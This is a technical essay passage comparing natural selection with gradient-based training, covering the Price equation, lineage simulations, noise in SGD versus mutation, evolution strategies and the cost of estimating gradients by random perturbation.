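Newton's method is the easiest of these to check. If the loss is 5*x*² and *x* is 1, the slope and the curvature are both 10. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives a step of 1, which lands exactly on the minimum. Adam's bias term is momentum, which keeps the parameters moving in the direction of their recent steps.

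The law fits nearly any change, so showing that a process fits it doesn't show much. If somebody lowered every parameter by 1 for no reason, that change would fit too, with *b* equal to −1 and the other terms equal to zero. Frank acknowledges this, calling the law at this stage "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts".

Frank (2026) makes the same point with a different argument in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, showing that the Price equation is the product rule from calculus, applied to changes of any size. An average is a sum of shares times values, so it can change because the shares change or because the values do. Economists use the same algebra to split wage differences into these two parts, and demographers use it for differences in mortality, but neither group treats the split as evidence of natural selection. Frank says that such a split has no causal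 meaning without added assumptions about causes.

The article also draws a closer parallel between selection and backpropagation. Both assign credit for success to individual parts of a system, genes or parameters, roughly according to what each part contributes while the others stay fixed. This helps explain why both can improve very complicated things piece by piece. However, backpropagation calculates the credit from a formula, while in a population it comes from some individuals leaving more offspring than others.

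In Gardner's account of the Price equation, a covariance counts as selection only if one of the two quantities is a fitness, meaning a growth factor that turns a type's old share of the population into its new one. When Frank's population shrinks to a point, as in a single network, there are no such shares, and *M* is a matrix that an engineer chose. Frank is right that the size of the step doesn't depend on where *M* came from, but whether anything was selected does depend on it.

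Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, propose a still broader theory, which they think may apply to the whole history of the universe. Its first principle is that every evolving system minimises a loss function. They assume this, so the theory can't be evidence for it. They also list replication as a separate principle, which suggests that minimising a loss function isn't enough to produce natural selection.

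Frank's law is still useful for translating between learning algorithms and evolutionary theory. It shows, for example, that Adam's momentum has no counterpart in Price's selection term. But *Direct From Darwin* calls the law "taxonomic rather than generative", because the law sorts algorithms without showing which of them a real population could carry out. Grimmer, the paper's author, tries to answer that harder question.

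### Following one lineage

Grimmer starts with an imaginary population that reproduces asexually and is so large that chance has no effect on how it evolves. Each individual has a genotype φ, a list of numbers like a network's parameters. In every generation, selection multiplies the number of individuals at each genotype by that genotype's fitness *F*(φ). Mutation then spreads the offspring out by adding a random number with variance μ² to each coordinate. The mutations don't depend on fitness and are, on average, equally large in every direction.

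Computing this for the whole population would be very hard, so Grimmer divides it into lineages. Asexual lineages never mix, and in this model each grows independently of the others. One can therefore follow each lineage separately and then combine them, weighting each by how much it has grown. The weights soon become very unequal. If two lineages start at the same size and one is 10% fitter in every generation, it outweighs the other by nearly 14,000 to one after 100 generations.

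Next, Grimmer considers a lineage whose genotypes form a narrow bell curve with mean φ and variance *V*. If the curve is narrow enough, the logarithm of fitness is close to a simple quadratic across it, and the next generation is also nearly a bell curve. Its mean and variance are approximately

$$\phi' = \phi + V\,\nabla \ln F(\phi), \qquad V' = V + \mu^2 I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, so that each direction gains the same variance. The first equation is gradient ascent on log fitness, with the variance as learning rate and preconditioner, as in Lande's equation. The second says that mutation keeps adding variance. Suppose the lineage starts from a single individual. It has no variance, so its mean doesn't move in the first generation. In the second, the mean moves by μ² times the gradient, in the third by 2μ² times the gradient, and so on. The lineage speeds up by itself.

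The lineage eventually becomes too wide for the approximation, so Grimmer follows only a random part of it. For example, a large group of people whose heights have a variance of 100 cm² can be divided into smaller groups that each have a variance of 64. The averages of the smaller groups then have a variance of 36, since the two variances must add up to 100. A smaller group picked at random has a narrower range of heights, but its average differs from the large group's by about 6 cm in a random direction.

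The same thing happens to the lineage. If the random choice removes a variance of *W*, the mean shifts by a random amount ξ with variance *W*:

$$\phi' = \phi + V\,\nabla \ln F(\phi) + \xi, \qquad V' = V + \mu^2 I - W$$

Rearranging the second equation gives what Grimmer calls the noise relation:

$$W = \mu^2 I - (V' - V)$$

Holding the variance steady requires removing exactly as much variance as mutation adds, so the noise has a variance of μ² in each direction. The noise is larger if the lineage is made narrower, because more variance has to be removed. Grimmer calls this scheme Darwinian Lineage Simulation.

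Grimmer identifies the random shift with genetic drift, but it differs from drift in the usual sense, which can lose a type for good. Nothing is lost in Grimmer's model, because the other lineages still exist. The population as a whole evolves without any randomness, and chance enters only in the choice of which lineage to follow. Grimmer acknowledges this and illustrates it with a maze in which every corridor is equally fit and the walls are deadly. A single lineage followed through the maze gets out only by drifting, but the whole population gets out without drift, because mutation spreads it into every corridor until part of it reaches the exit.

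### The environment as a mini-batch

The model so far has a fixed landscape, whereas in SGD the slope changes at every step because each step uses a different mini-batch. Grimmer reproduces this by letting the environment change. Each generation of a bird species might grow up somewhere different, such as a desert, a swamp or a city, with different predators in each. The lineage then climbs the gradient for its current environment.

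Suppose the slope of log fitness for some trait is +3 in wet years and −1 in dry years, and wet and dry years are equally common. The trait increases in wet years and decreases by less in dry ones, so on average it follows a slope of +1. Similarly, SGD takes some steps that suit one mini-batch and not the next, but on average it follows the gradient for all the data. The full range of environments corresponds to the dataset, the environment of one generation to a mini-batch, and log fitness to the loss with its sign reversed.

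This undermines the common comparison between mini-batch noise and drift. Both involve random sampling, but in Grimmer's model a mini-batch changes the slope for the whole population at once, while drift moves a lineage whatever the slope is. If a network reaches a point where the gradient is zero on every mini-batch, SGD stops, but a lineage in the equivalent position would keep drifting.

### The noise that SGD lacks

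*Direct From Darwin* lists SGD among the algorithms that are compatible with evolution, but the exact claim is narrower. Consider gradient ascent with a learning rate of σ² and added bell-curve noise of variance *w*², the same in every direction. According to Grimmer, it is a faithful simulation of a lineage if, for some fixed mutation variance μ²,

$$w^2 = \mu^2 - (\sigma'^2 - \sigma^2)$$

where σ′² is the learning rate at the next step. Ordinary SGD adds no such noise. Its mini-batch noise can't fill the gap, since that already plays the part of the environment. The result is therefore about SGD plus a specific amount of extra noise.

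Ordinary SGD has *w* = 0, so it seems to fit only in the limit where mutation disappears and the variance stays fixed. For a constant learning rate, this follows from the relation, which reduces to *w*² = μ².

The inference fails for other schedules. If the learning rate rises by exactly μ² at every step, the relation requires no noise, even with plenty of mutation. Engineers often raise the learning rate early in training, which they call a warm-up. If the learning rate instead falls as *c*/*t*, where *t* counts the steps, the noise must have a variance of μ² + *c*/(*t*² + *t*), which is above zero even without mutation. With *c* = 0.1, the learning rate goes from 0.01 at step 10 to about 0.009 at step 11, and the noise needs a standard deviation of at least 0.03. Grimmer notes that modern methods nearly always lower the learning rate as training goes on. Ordinary SGD might therefore fit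 this version of the relation during the warm-up but not during the long decline that follows.

Even the constant learning rate is a simplification, because the relation above leaves out curvature. Near a fitness peak, selection removes individuals on both sides, which reduces the lineage's variance. Grimmer's fuller equations include this effect. Without mutation, the lineage therefore stops matching gradient ascent with a constant learning rate. Suppose that log fitness is −φ²/2, the variance starts at 0.01, and there is no mutation. After 100 generations, the variance has halved and the lineage has covered half of the distance to the peak. Gradient ascent with a constant learning rate of 0.01 would have covered 63% of it. After 900 generations, the lineage still has 10% of the distance to go, while gradient ascent has about 0.01%.

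In this example, a mutation variance of about 0.0001 per generation replaces the variance that selection removes. The variance stays at 0.01 without any random choice of sub-population, and so without any noise. Noiseless gradient ascent at a constant learning rate can therefore be compatible with some mutation, which contradicts the inference. But this depends on the curvature staying the same. With many parameters, the lineage would also keep more variance in flatter directions, so it would match a preconditioned method rather than plain SGD, unless the curvature was equal in every direction.

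The added noise can matter a lot in practice. Grimmer tried noisy gradient ascent on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem shaped like a narrow, curving ridge. For the approximation to hold on such a sharp ridge, the lineage's variance had to be about 0.000003, while the mutation variance was 0.0001. Selection had hardly any effect, and the lineage wandered more or less at random.

Adam gets along the ridge easily, but it breaks Grimmer's rules even with the noise added. Its momentum keeps it moving in its previous direction on a flat stretch, where a lineage without a fitness gradient could only drift. Grimmer's repair turns past progress in a direction into extra variance along it, which strengthens selection in that direction but can't move the lineage by itself. The repaired version also passed the test.

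Adam fits Frank's law without modification, because the law has a bias term that can include the momentum. Grimmer's framework excludes Adam, so its conditions are a real restriction, though not a very demanding one. Newton-like methods, approximations of natural gradient descent and Muon can all satisfy them with the right noise and, where necessary, a small change in timing. The timing matters because one has to choose the width of the next sub-population before knowing its mean, so the preconditioner can't use the gradient at the new point.

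The framework is so permissive because the variance of a lineage is only a choice about which individuals to follow. In Grimmer's extreme case, someone follows a single individual in every generation. That lineage has no variance, undergoes no selection and wanders at random. It is still a faithful simulation by Grimmer's standard, because all the selection appears later, when one weights the lineages by their growth. Only the whole weighted collection of runs simulates evolution. An engineer who trains one network, even with the right noise added, has followed one lineage of an imaginary population without comparing it with the others.

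### What the population has to be like

Grimmer's result depends on asexual reproduction, because if parents from different lineages had offspring together, there would be no separate lineages to follow. Lande's equation doesn't need this assumption, and biologists use it mainly for sexual populations.

The variance must also be small compared with the distance over which the landscape changes shape. A lineage that has spread across two fitness peaks no longer forms a single bell curve, and the gradient at its mean may be a poor predictor of the direction in which its members evolve.

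Finally, a variant's fitness must not depend on its competitors. Suppose a variant does well only while it is rare, perhaps because predators learn to look for the common type. The growth of its lineage then depends on how large the other lineages are, so we can't calculate each lineage's growth separately and add up the results. The slope that a lineage climbs also changes as the others grow or shrink.

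## Where does the mathematical equivalence stop?

Mutation and selection match gradient descent in the average direction of a small step, but not in much else. The random part of the step is different, finding the direction takes more work, and the proofs don't cover cases where one variant's success depends on the others. These limits are easy to see in a theorem by Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher who listed its assumptions one by one, and a critic then examined them closely.

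### A clone and a mutant

In Sourbut's model, a parent with genome *x*, a list of numbers, splits into an exact copy and a mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent. The mutant's chance of winning depends only on how much fitter it is than the copy, and a bigger advantage never lowers it. If the copy wins, nothing has changed and it splits in its turn, so a step happens only when a mutant wins. The probability that the step is a particular mutation *m* is proportional to

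$$P_m(m)\;P_s\big(f(x+m)-f(x)\big)$$

where *P*_m is the probability of the mutation, *P*_s is the mutant's chance of winning, and *f* is fitness, which here means a fixed score.

For small mutations, the rest of the proof is much like the symmetry argument for the Metropolis rule. Sideways movements cancel on average, and uphill mutations are selected more often than downhill ones, so the average step points straight up the gradient.

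Suppose fitness rises by 1 for each unit travelled east and doesn't change to the north or south. Mutations are 0.1 long and are equally likely to go in each of the four compass directions. A mutant's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ*f*)), where Δ*f* is its fitness advantage. A mutant to the east wins 52.5% of the time, one to the west 47.5%, and one to the north or south 50%. Of all the winning mutants, 26.25% go east and 23.75% go west, so the average step is 0.0025 to the east. Each individual step is 0.1 long, forty times as long as the average step, and is nearly as likely to go west as east.

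Sourbut concludes that natural selection, in this simplified form, is SGD. The proof relies on six assumptions, and Sourbut acknowledges that none of them is entirely true of living things.

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Fitness is a fixed function of the genome | There may be no single slope to follow |
| The genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers | Neighbouring genomes differ in fitness, but there is no exact gradient |
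| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | The average step leans towards the commoner or larger mutations |
| Mutations are infinitely small | The step also depends on the curvature of the landscape |
| The population has only one or two members | Several mutants may compete at once |
| Genomes never mix | Offspring combine mutations from different parents |

If mutations to the west were twice as common as mutations to the east in the example, the average step would go west, which is downhill, because selection is too weak to make up the difference. If mutations were instead longer along some directions but equally likely to go either way, the average step would still go uphill, but it would be stretched along those directions, as with the preconditioner in Lande's equation.

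A mutation of finite size lands some distance from the parent, so the curvature of the loss landscape affects which mutations are selected. An SGD step of any size uses only the slope at the starting point. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, finds that evolution can stop matching gradient descent once the slope is no longer large compared with the mutation size times the sharpest curvature. This happens near a minimum, where the slope falls to zero while the curvature remains. On a network with 241 parameters, the average loss over 480 runs followed gradient descent until roughly that point.

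### Noise from data and noise from mutation

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, objected that "stochastic gradient descent" refers to gradient descent with a particular kind of noise. The noise in SGD comes from sampling the data, while in Sourbut's model it comes from the mutations.

To show the difference, nostalgebraist described two parameters whose slopes are zero over the whole dataset but rise and fall together from one example to the next. Suppose a model predicts *a* + *b* whatever the input, both parameters start at zero, and the right answer is +1 for half of the examples and −1 for the rest. The loss is half the squared error. On an example with the answer +1, both slopes are −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 SGD raises both parameters by 0.1. On an example with the answer −1, it lowers both by 0.1. A mini-batch with three +1s and one −1 raises both by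 0.05. The two parameters always get the same update, so *a* − *b* stays at zero throughout training.

A mutation, on the other hand, is as likely to raise one parameter and lower the other as to move both the same way. Selection can't correct the resulting changes in *a* − *b*, because they don't affect the loss, so *a* − *b* wanders further and further from zero.

Real networks are more like this example than like the theorem. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, give the covariance of the mini-batch noise as

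$$C = \frac{1}{B}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\ell_i\,\nabla\ell_i^{\top} - g\,g^{\top}\right]$$

where *B* is the size of the mini-batch, ∇ℓ_i is the gradient on example *i*, and *g* is the gradient on all *N* examples. For the tiny model and a mini-batch of one, every entry of *C* is 1, which means perfect correlation. For independent mutations, every entry off the diagonal would be zero.

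Zhang and colleagues also measured *C* in a network that classifies small photographs. They found an average correlation of about 0.07 between the noise components along the loss surface's different directions of curvature. The correlation was about 0.2 after they rotated the noise at random, so the real noise lines up with the curvature. The noise is also stronger in directions where the surface curves more. In the layers they analysed, ten times the curvature went with between ten and a hundred times the noise variance.

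The unevenness of SGD's noise across directions can affect where training ends up. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared SGD with gradient descent plus equal noise in every direction. SGD was better at escaping sharp minima, which are narrow dips in the loss, and reaching flatter ones, where networks typically do better on new data. A review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), accordingly warns against using gradient descent with equal noise in every direction as a model of SGD.

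Mini-batch noise also fades as the network improves. According to *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026), the variance from sampling examples shrinks with the square of the remaining error, so halving the error cuts it to about a quarter. Random mistakes in the labels cause noise that doesn't fade. In experiments on simple linear networks without such mistakes, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that SGD ends exactly on the right solution, while gradient descent with added Gaussian noise ends scattered around it.

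Sourbut replied that fitness could be an average over many environments, with each generation sampling a few, and that this could produce correlated steps. This is possible, and Grimmer's changing environments work in much the same way. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) also describes SGD like this, as deterministic motion on a landscape that changes with every mini-batch. But changing environments add correlated noise without removing the independent noise of mutation, so *a* − *b* would still wander. The reply therefore does not answer the objection to equivalence, and supports only the weaker claim that evolution in a changing environment resembles SGD with extra noise.

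The noise in SGD can also carry information. Suppose a machine has many switches, each randomly on or off, and a light that comes on if an odd number of the switches in some hidden set are on. The task is to predict the light. A guess that has the hidden set right except for one switch is correct half of the time, so its average score can't distinguish it from a random guess. Computer scientists call this a parity problem, and *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) explains that no efficient method can solve it from averages of this kind.

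Evolution as the computer scientist Leslie Valiant formalised it therefore cannot solve the problem. In his model, selection acts on a mutant's overall performance. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) states the main theorem about the model, which is that what can evolve is exactly what one can learn from the correlation between a candidate's answers and the right ones.

Individual examples are much more useful than averages, because each one gives an equation, and with enough equations one can solve for the hidden set. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that SGD can imitate any method that learns from individual examples, provided that it computes gradients precisely enough. With a mini-batch of 100 and slopes between −1 and 1, the rounding has to be finer than 1/800. SGD can therefore efficiently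 learn some things that can't evolve in Valiant's model. But the proof uses specially designed networks, and with coarse rounding and large mini-batches SGD is no more powerful than learning from averages. It's unclear how much this advantage matters in ordinary training.

### Step size and symmetry

nostalgebraist also objected that the learning rate in Sourbut's model depends on how steep the slope is, which isn't so in SGD, and asked when it would be constant. There is a fairly good answer to this. In the compass example, doubling the slope raises the eastern mutant's chance of winning to 55.0% and the average step from 0.0025 to 0.0050, just as a constant learning rate would. The same is true of any rule under which a neutral mutant sometimes wins and the chance of winning rises smoothly with fitness, so long as the mutations are small enough. If the fitter of the two always wins, however,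 the average step is equally long on every slope. The objection therefore holds for strict selection but not for gentle selection.

Sourbut considered the step size a minor detail, since refinements such as Adam change it too, and doubted that the difference between SGD and Adam matters to the conclusions people want to draw. nostalgebraist answered that engineers keep inventing new optimisers because the differences matter. Adam, for instance, is much faster than SGD and finds solutions with different characteristics. Who is right depends on the conclusion, since the difference matters when choosing an optimiser but not when arguing that training lacks foresight.

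The need for small steps is more serious, because SGD works in practice with fairly large ones. Ignashin and colleagues show that this can change the outcome. In their simplest case, the loss is a quadratic function of one parameter, and its curvature averages λ and varies between mini-batches with variance Γ. The usual small-step approximation predicts that the parameter stays within a stable range around the minimum if ηΓ < 2λ, where η is the learning rate. The true condition is ηΓ < λ(2 − ηλ). With λ = 1 and η = 0.5, the approximation predicts stability for any Γ below 4, but the fluctuations of real SGD grow exponentially when Γ is above 3. A conclusion that holds in the small-step limit may therefore fail for an actual training run.

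Nostalgebraist also argued that the gradient was bound to appear. The mutations favour no direction, and a very small mutation can test only the slope, so the gradient is the only special direction in the problem. The average step must therefore be zero or point along or against the gradient. Nostalgebraist argued that, by this standard, practically every optimiser that doesn't explicitly calculate curvature is equivalent to gradient descent.

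This is correct, and it explains why Choi and others found that so many different acceptance rules lead to the same limit. The theorem still holds, but it is weak evidence of any special relationship between evolution and training, because adjusting a recipe by trial and error also follows a gradient on average.

Sourbut later accepted that calling the result "SGD" without qualification might mislead, and instead placed selection in the broader class of stochastic gradient methods. The broader classification seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than equivalence.

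### The price of a direction

Mutation tries directions at random, and in a large network nearly all of them are almost at right angles to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For a random direction and the gradient in *N* dimensions, its absolute value is typically about 1/√*N*. With a billion parameters this is about 0.00003, which is an angle of 89.998 degrees. Flügel, Coquelin and colleagues (2024), in a different paper also called *Beyond Backpropagation*, give the average more exactly as √(2/(π*N*)).

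One could measure the slope along many random directions and average the results to estimate the gradient. But *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) shows that an estimate from one direction has a variance of *N* − 1 times the squared length of the gradient, where *N* is the number of parameters. With a billion parameters, one would have to average about a billion directions to make the typical error as small as the gradient.

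Backpropagation calculates the direction directly. The loss is a single number at the end of a long chain of calculations, so a program can work backwards from it and reuse each intermediate result for all the parameters that contributed to it. According to Flügel and colleagues, this takes about twice as long as the forward calculation, and the ratio doesn't grow with the number of parameters.

Perturbing a layer's outputs instead of its weights can narrow the gap. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and the analysis in *An Educated Guess* (2026) implies that perturbing the outputs would make the variance 1,000 times smaller. But the program then has to use the chain rule to work out the changes to the weights, which is part of what backpropagation does.

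The tiny cosine also makes mutation look worse than it is. A mutation that changes each of a billion parameters by about σ has a total length of about 32,000σ, and multiplying this by the cosine gives σ again, so *N* drops out. The real limit is how large σ can be before the sideways movement does more harm than the forward movement does good, and this depends on how sharply the loss curves in all the other directions. From this, Whitelam estimates how many mutations it takes to make as much progress as one step of gradient descent:

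$$S = 2\pi\,\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

where the λ_k are the curvatures in *N* independent directions and λ_max is the largest of them.

If the curvature is the same in every direction, *S* is 2π*N*, or about six billion for a network with a billion parameters. This fits Flügel and colleagues' finding that, on a perfectly round bowl, estimating the gradient from one random direction worked worse as the number of dimensions rose. But the loss surfaces of neural networks tend to be nearly flat in most directions and sharply curved in a few. The *k*-th largest curvature falls roughly as *k*^(−*a*), and Whitelam cites measurements of *a* between about 0.8 and 1.3. At *a* = 1.3, *S* levels off at about 25 as the network grows. At *a* = 0.8, *S* is about 2,000 for a billion parameters.

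Producing more offspring doesn't help much. Choosing the best of 1,000 mutants increases progress per generation only eight- or ninefold, but the program has to evaluate the loss 1,000 times instead of once.

Whitelam presents the estimate as a scaling argument, not a proof. It assumes a bowl-shaped loss with fixed curvature, which real networks may not have. It also assumes that mutations are always the best size and that the program compares parent and mutant on the exact loss, without mini-batch noise. Still, the estimate may help explain how researchers have trained networks with a billion parameters by such methods. Backpropagation still needs far less computation wherever it works, but 1/√*N* is a poor guide to the size of the difference.

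### Rivals, species and selfish genes

The equivalence assumes a fixed fitness function, and this is the assumption that fails most seriously in biology. Under frequency-dependent selection, a variant's fitness depends on which other variants are present, so there may be no fixed score that selection increases. Suppose type A outcompetes B, B outcompetes C, and C outcompetes A, as in rock, paper, scissors. No fixed score can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. The types can keep replacing one another without the population getting any better overall.

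In other cases the population settles into a mixture. For example, parents who have offspring of the rarer sex get more grandchildren, so neither the tendency to have sons nor the tendency to have daughters takes over completely. The limit theorems don't cover these cases because they assume each mutation either spreads to the whole population or disappears.

Something somewhat like frequency dependence occurs inside a network, because one neuron's usefulness depends on what the others already do. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes a theory that treats the neurons in a very wide layer as a population, where each neuron's gradient depends on the distribution of all of them. The neurons' parameters change, but the neurons don't copy themselves or replace one another. The loss is also a fixed function of all the parameters together, so gradient descent with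 small steps on the full dataset can't cycle as rock-paper-scissors dynamics can.

Sourbut found a way to include a larger population by dropping the last two assumptions in the table together. If organisms mix their genes thoroughly, many mutations can spread at the same time, and each one eventually spreads to the whole population or dies out. If the mutations are also small enough, they don't affect one another's chances of spreading. Each successful mutation is then, on average, a step up the gradient, and so is their sum. This model is closer to sexual reproduction than the one with a clone and a mutant, but Sourbut only sketched the proof, and the result still requires a fixed fitness function.

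The sketch leaves out one of the main benefits of sex, which is that it can combine improvements that arose in different individuals. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* describes Varun Kanade's extension of Valiant's model, in which evolution with recombination is equivalent to many learners working in parallel and sharing what they find. The number of generations it needs depends mainly on the number of rounds of parallel work, not on the total amount of work. SGD on a single network can process many examples in parallel, but it can't combine improvements from different networks.

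Thorough mixing also prevents the population from splitting into species. nostalgebraist expected a real population on a neural network's loss surface to split quickly. At a saddle point, for example, the surface falls away on two opposite sides, and part of the population would go down each. The population would soon look like many separate runs of gradient descent rather than one. Sourbut agreed that the models exclude splitting but thought this irrelevant to what a trained network is like. That seems fair for a single network, which can't split. But splitting happens in evolution and not in SGD, so it counts against the equivalence.

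Genes within one organism can also compete. Normally, each of a parent's two copies of a gene has a 50% chance of reaching each child. Suppose a variant reaches 90% of the children but causes its carriers to have 20% fewer of them. While it's rare, it becomes 44% more common in every generation, because 0.9 × 0.8 is 0.72, compared with 0.5 for a normal gene. It spreads even though it harms every organism that carries it. The limit theorems don't cover this, because they assign fitness only to whole genomes. SGD has no equivalent either, because a parameter can't make extra copies of itself and every parameter changes according to its effect on the same loss.

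Some other ways of training AI are closer to evolution in these respects. In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does, and a strategy that scores well now may score badly later. In population-based training, engineers train many networks at once, often using a fixed score, and occasionally overwrite the worst with altered copies of the best. Sourbut suggests that natural selection is like SGD locally but more like a combination of these two methods globally. Both methods usually still use SGD or something like it to compute the individual steps.

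## Do networks trained by mutation resemble networks trained by gradients?

Networks trained by random mutation and by gradient descent can reach similar scores, but they often end up with very different parameters. How much the parameters differ depends mainly on the size of the mutations and how many the program tries before each step. Whitelam and colleagues found a close match in small networks trained with tiny mutations. Most other researchers who compared the two methods on networks with millions or billions of parameters used evolution strategies, which average many mutations instead of keeping or discarding one at a time.

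### How an evolution strategy estimates a gradient

An evolution strategy keeps a single parameter vector θ. At each step, the program makes *N* copies of the network, adds random noise to each copy's parameters and scores it. It then moves θ according to the scores:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\hat g$$

Here ε_i is the list of random numbers for copy *i*, σ sets the size of the perturbation, *R*_i is the copy's reward, and α is the learning rate.

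Suppose there is one parameter, the reward is now 6, and it rises by 3 for each unit that the parameter increases. With σ = 0.1, the program tries one copy with ε = 1 and another with ε = −1, and they score 6.3 and 5.7. The sum is 6.3 − 5.7 = 0.6, and dividing by *N*σ = 0.2 gives 3, the slope. When the perturbations are random, the 6 usually doesn't cancel exactly, so programs often subtract the average reward first. A copy that scores below average then moves θ away from its own perturbation, so low-scoring copies are as useful as high-scoring ones.

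Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) call the copies "pseudo-offspring" because none of them survives the step. OpenAI had just shown that such a method could compete with gradient-based reinforcement learning, and *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* investigates how closely it follows the gradient. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with about 3.3 million parameters to recognise the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image collection, and computed the true gradient alongside the method's estimate at every step.

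With 10,000 copies per step, the correlation between the estimated gradient and the true one averaged only 3.9%. Yet the network reached 96.99% accuracy after 2,000 steps, compared with 98.69% for the same network trained with backpropagation. A poor estimate can still work because, as with single mutations, the random errors partly cancel over many steps. The true gradient also varies between mini-batches, with a correlation of about 39% between the gradients from two random ones.

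Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to the true gradient until it was as inaccurate as the evolution strategy's estimate. Training with this noisy gradient produced an accuracy curve almost identical to the evolution strategy's. Even the small rises and falls matched, so they must have come from the mini-batches that both runs shared. This is good evidence that an evolution strategy with small perturbations behaves like SGD with extra noise.

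More copies reduce the noise, but slowly. Noisy SGD needed a correlation of about 20% to come close to ordinary SGD after 40,000 steps (98.99% accuracy against 99.11%). To reach that correlation, the evolution strategy needed about 274,000 copies per step. That is 27 times as many copies for about five times the correlation, which fits the usual rule that averaging n samples divides random error by the square root of n.

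### Larger perturbations and flat minima

The perturbations in the digit experiment were small (σ = 0.002). Larger ones smooth the reward landscape, as a widely spread population does, so on average the estimate is the gradient of the mean reward across the perturbed copies, not the gradient of the unperturbed network's reward. If the reward is a quadratic function, the two gradients are identical, however large the perturbations. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that this also holds for a kind of perturbation that needs less computation and that engineers use on language models. For more complicated reward functions, the two gradients can point in different directions.

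*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hill that has a hole at the summit. With σ = 0.16, the evolution strategy moved its centre into the hole, where the reward is zero, because most of the copies landed on the high ground around it. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as an ordinary gradient method does.

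To test whether this matters for real networks, they also trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk. They used an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, which is a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. Once all three had reached similar scores, they added random noise to the weights and measured how much of its score each network kept. The networks trained by the evolution strategy were significantly more robust than the others.

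Mutation alone can't explain the difference. The genetic algorithm kept and mutated the best 5% of its population, and its networks were even less robust than TRPO's. It used mutations about nine times smaller, because larger ones destabilised it, but its networks were more fragile than the evolution strategy's even when tested with those smaller mutations. The evolution strategy's networks were robust because it optimised the average score of the cloud.

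With large enough perturbations, the same averaging favours flat minima, where the loss rises slowly, over sharp ones. Near a minimum, perturbing a parameter raises the average loss by about *c*σ²/2, where *c* is the curvature. Suppose a sharp minimum has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, while a flat one has a loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1. With σ = 0.1, the average loss is 0.5 around the sharp minimum and 0.105 around the flat one, so the averaging favours the flat one. With σ = 0.01, the averages are 0.005 and about 0.1, so it favours the sharp one.

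Evolution can show the same preference. *Direct From Darwin* describes research on self-copying computer programs in which high mutation rates favoured robustness to mutation over peak fitness, an effect known as "survival of the flattest". A very fit organism gains little if most of its offspring carry mutations that ruin its advantage. In an evolution strategy, the averaging produces this preference without competition between lineages, so a similar result isn't enough to show that a similar process produced it.

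### Choosing the best of many mutants

An algorithm closer to biology would keep the best mutation instead of averaging many. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) define a class of such algorithms, named after the population geneticists Gillespie and Orr. The underlying model assumes strong selection and, like the algorithm of Paixão and colleagues, mutations rare enough to spread through a population one at a time. The new algorithms don't simulate that spread. They make random changes to one network, score each change separately and keep the best. The class excludes evolution strategies, which combine changes, and genetic algorithms that mix the parameters of two parents.

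The main theorem is that the best of *N* small mutations converges to the SGD step as *N* grows, provided that the loss surface is smooth, the gradient isn't zero and the steps are very short. Over a short enough distance, a smooth surface is nearly a tilted plane, so the lowest point within reach is directly downhill. With enough random mutations, one will land close to that point. Both methods use the same mini-batch, so unlike the result of Whitelam and colleagues, the theorem includes the noise from sampling data. But it assumes that the maximum length of a mutation equals the length of the SGD step. If the maximum length were fixed, the steps would not get shorter on gentler slopes as SGD's do.

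The number of attempts mutation needs is a much bigger problem. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction falls within a given angle of the gradient. For an angle of 30 degrees, the chance is about one in 15 with three parameters and about one in 10³¹ with 100. They accept that getting this close is unrealistic for any network with more than about 100 parameters.

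A search may not have to find one particular SGD step, because SGD itself could take many different ones. In a digit-recognising network with about 10,000 parameters, the most common angle between the updates from two mini-batches of four images was about 80 degrees. If so many directions lead to learning, a small population might find one of them. In a test with 20 mutations per step and settings copied from SGD, the network passed 60% accuracy after 800 steps, compared with 10% for guessing.

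This shows that a small population can train a network, but not that it takes the same path as SGD. Two methods can reduce the loss by different paths, and 20 attempts are far from the limit in the theorem.

The paper also concludes that averaging mutations is probably a mistake. The angles between beneficial mutations were statistically indistinguishable from those between random ones, which suggested that they had no common direction. But in a large network, a common direction is almost undetectable when mutations are compared in pairs, and it can still emerge when many are averaged, which is how evolution strategies work. Suppose that each beneficial mutation has a cosine of 0.01 with the gradient and is otherwise random. Two such mutations have a cosine of only 0.0001 with each other, which would be very hard to detect, yet the average of 10,000 of them lies at about 45 degrees to the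 gradient.

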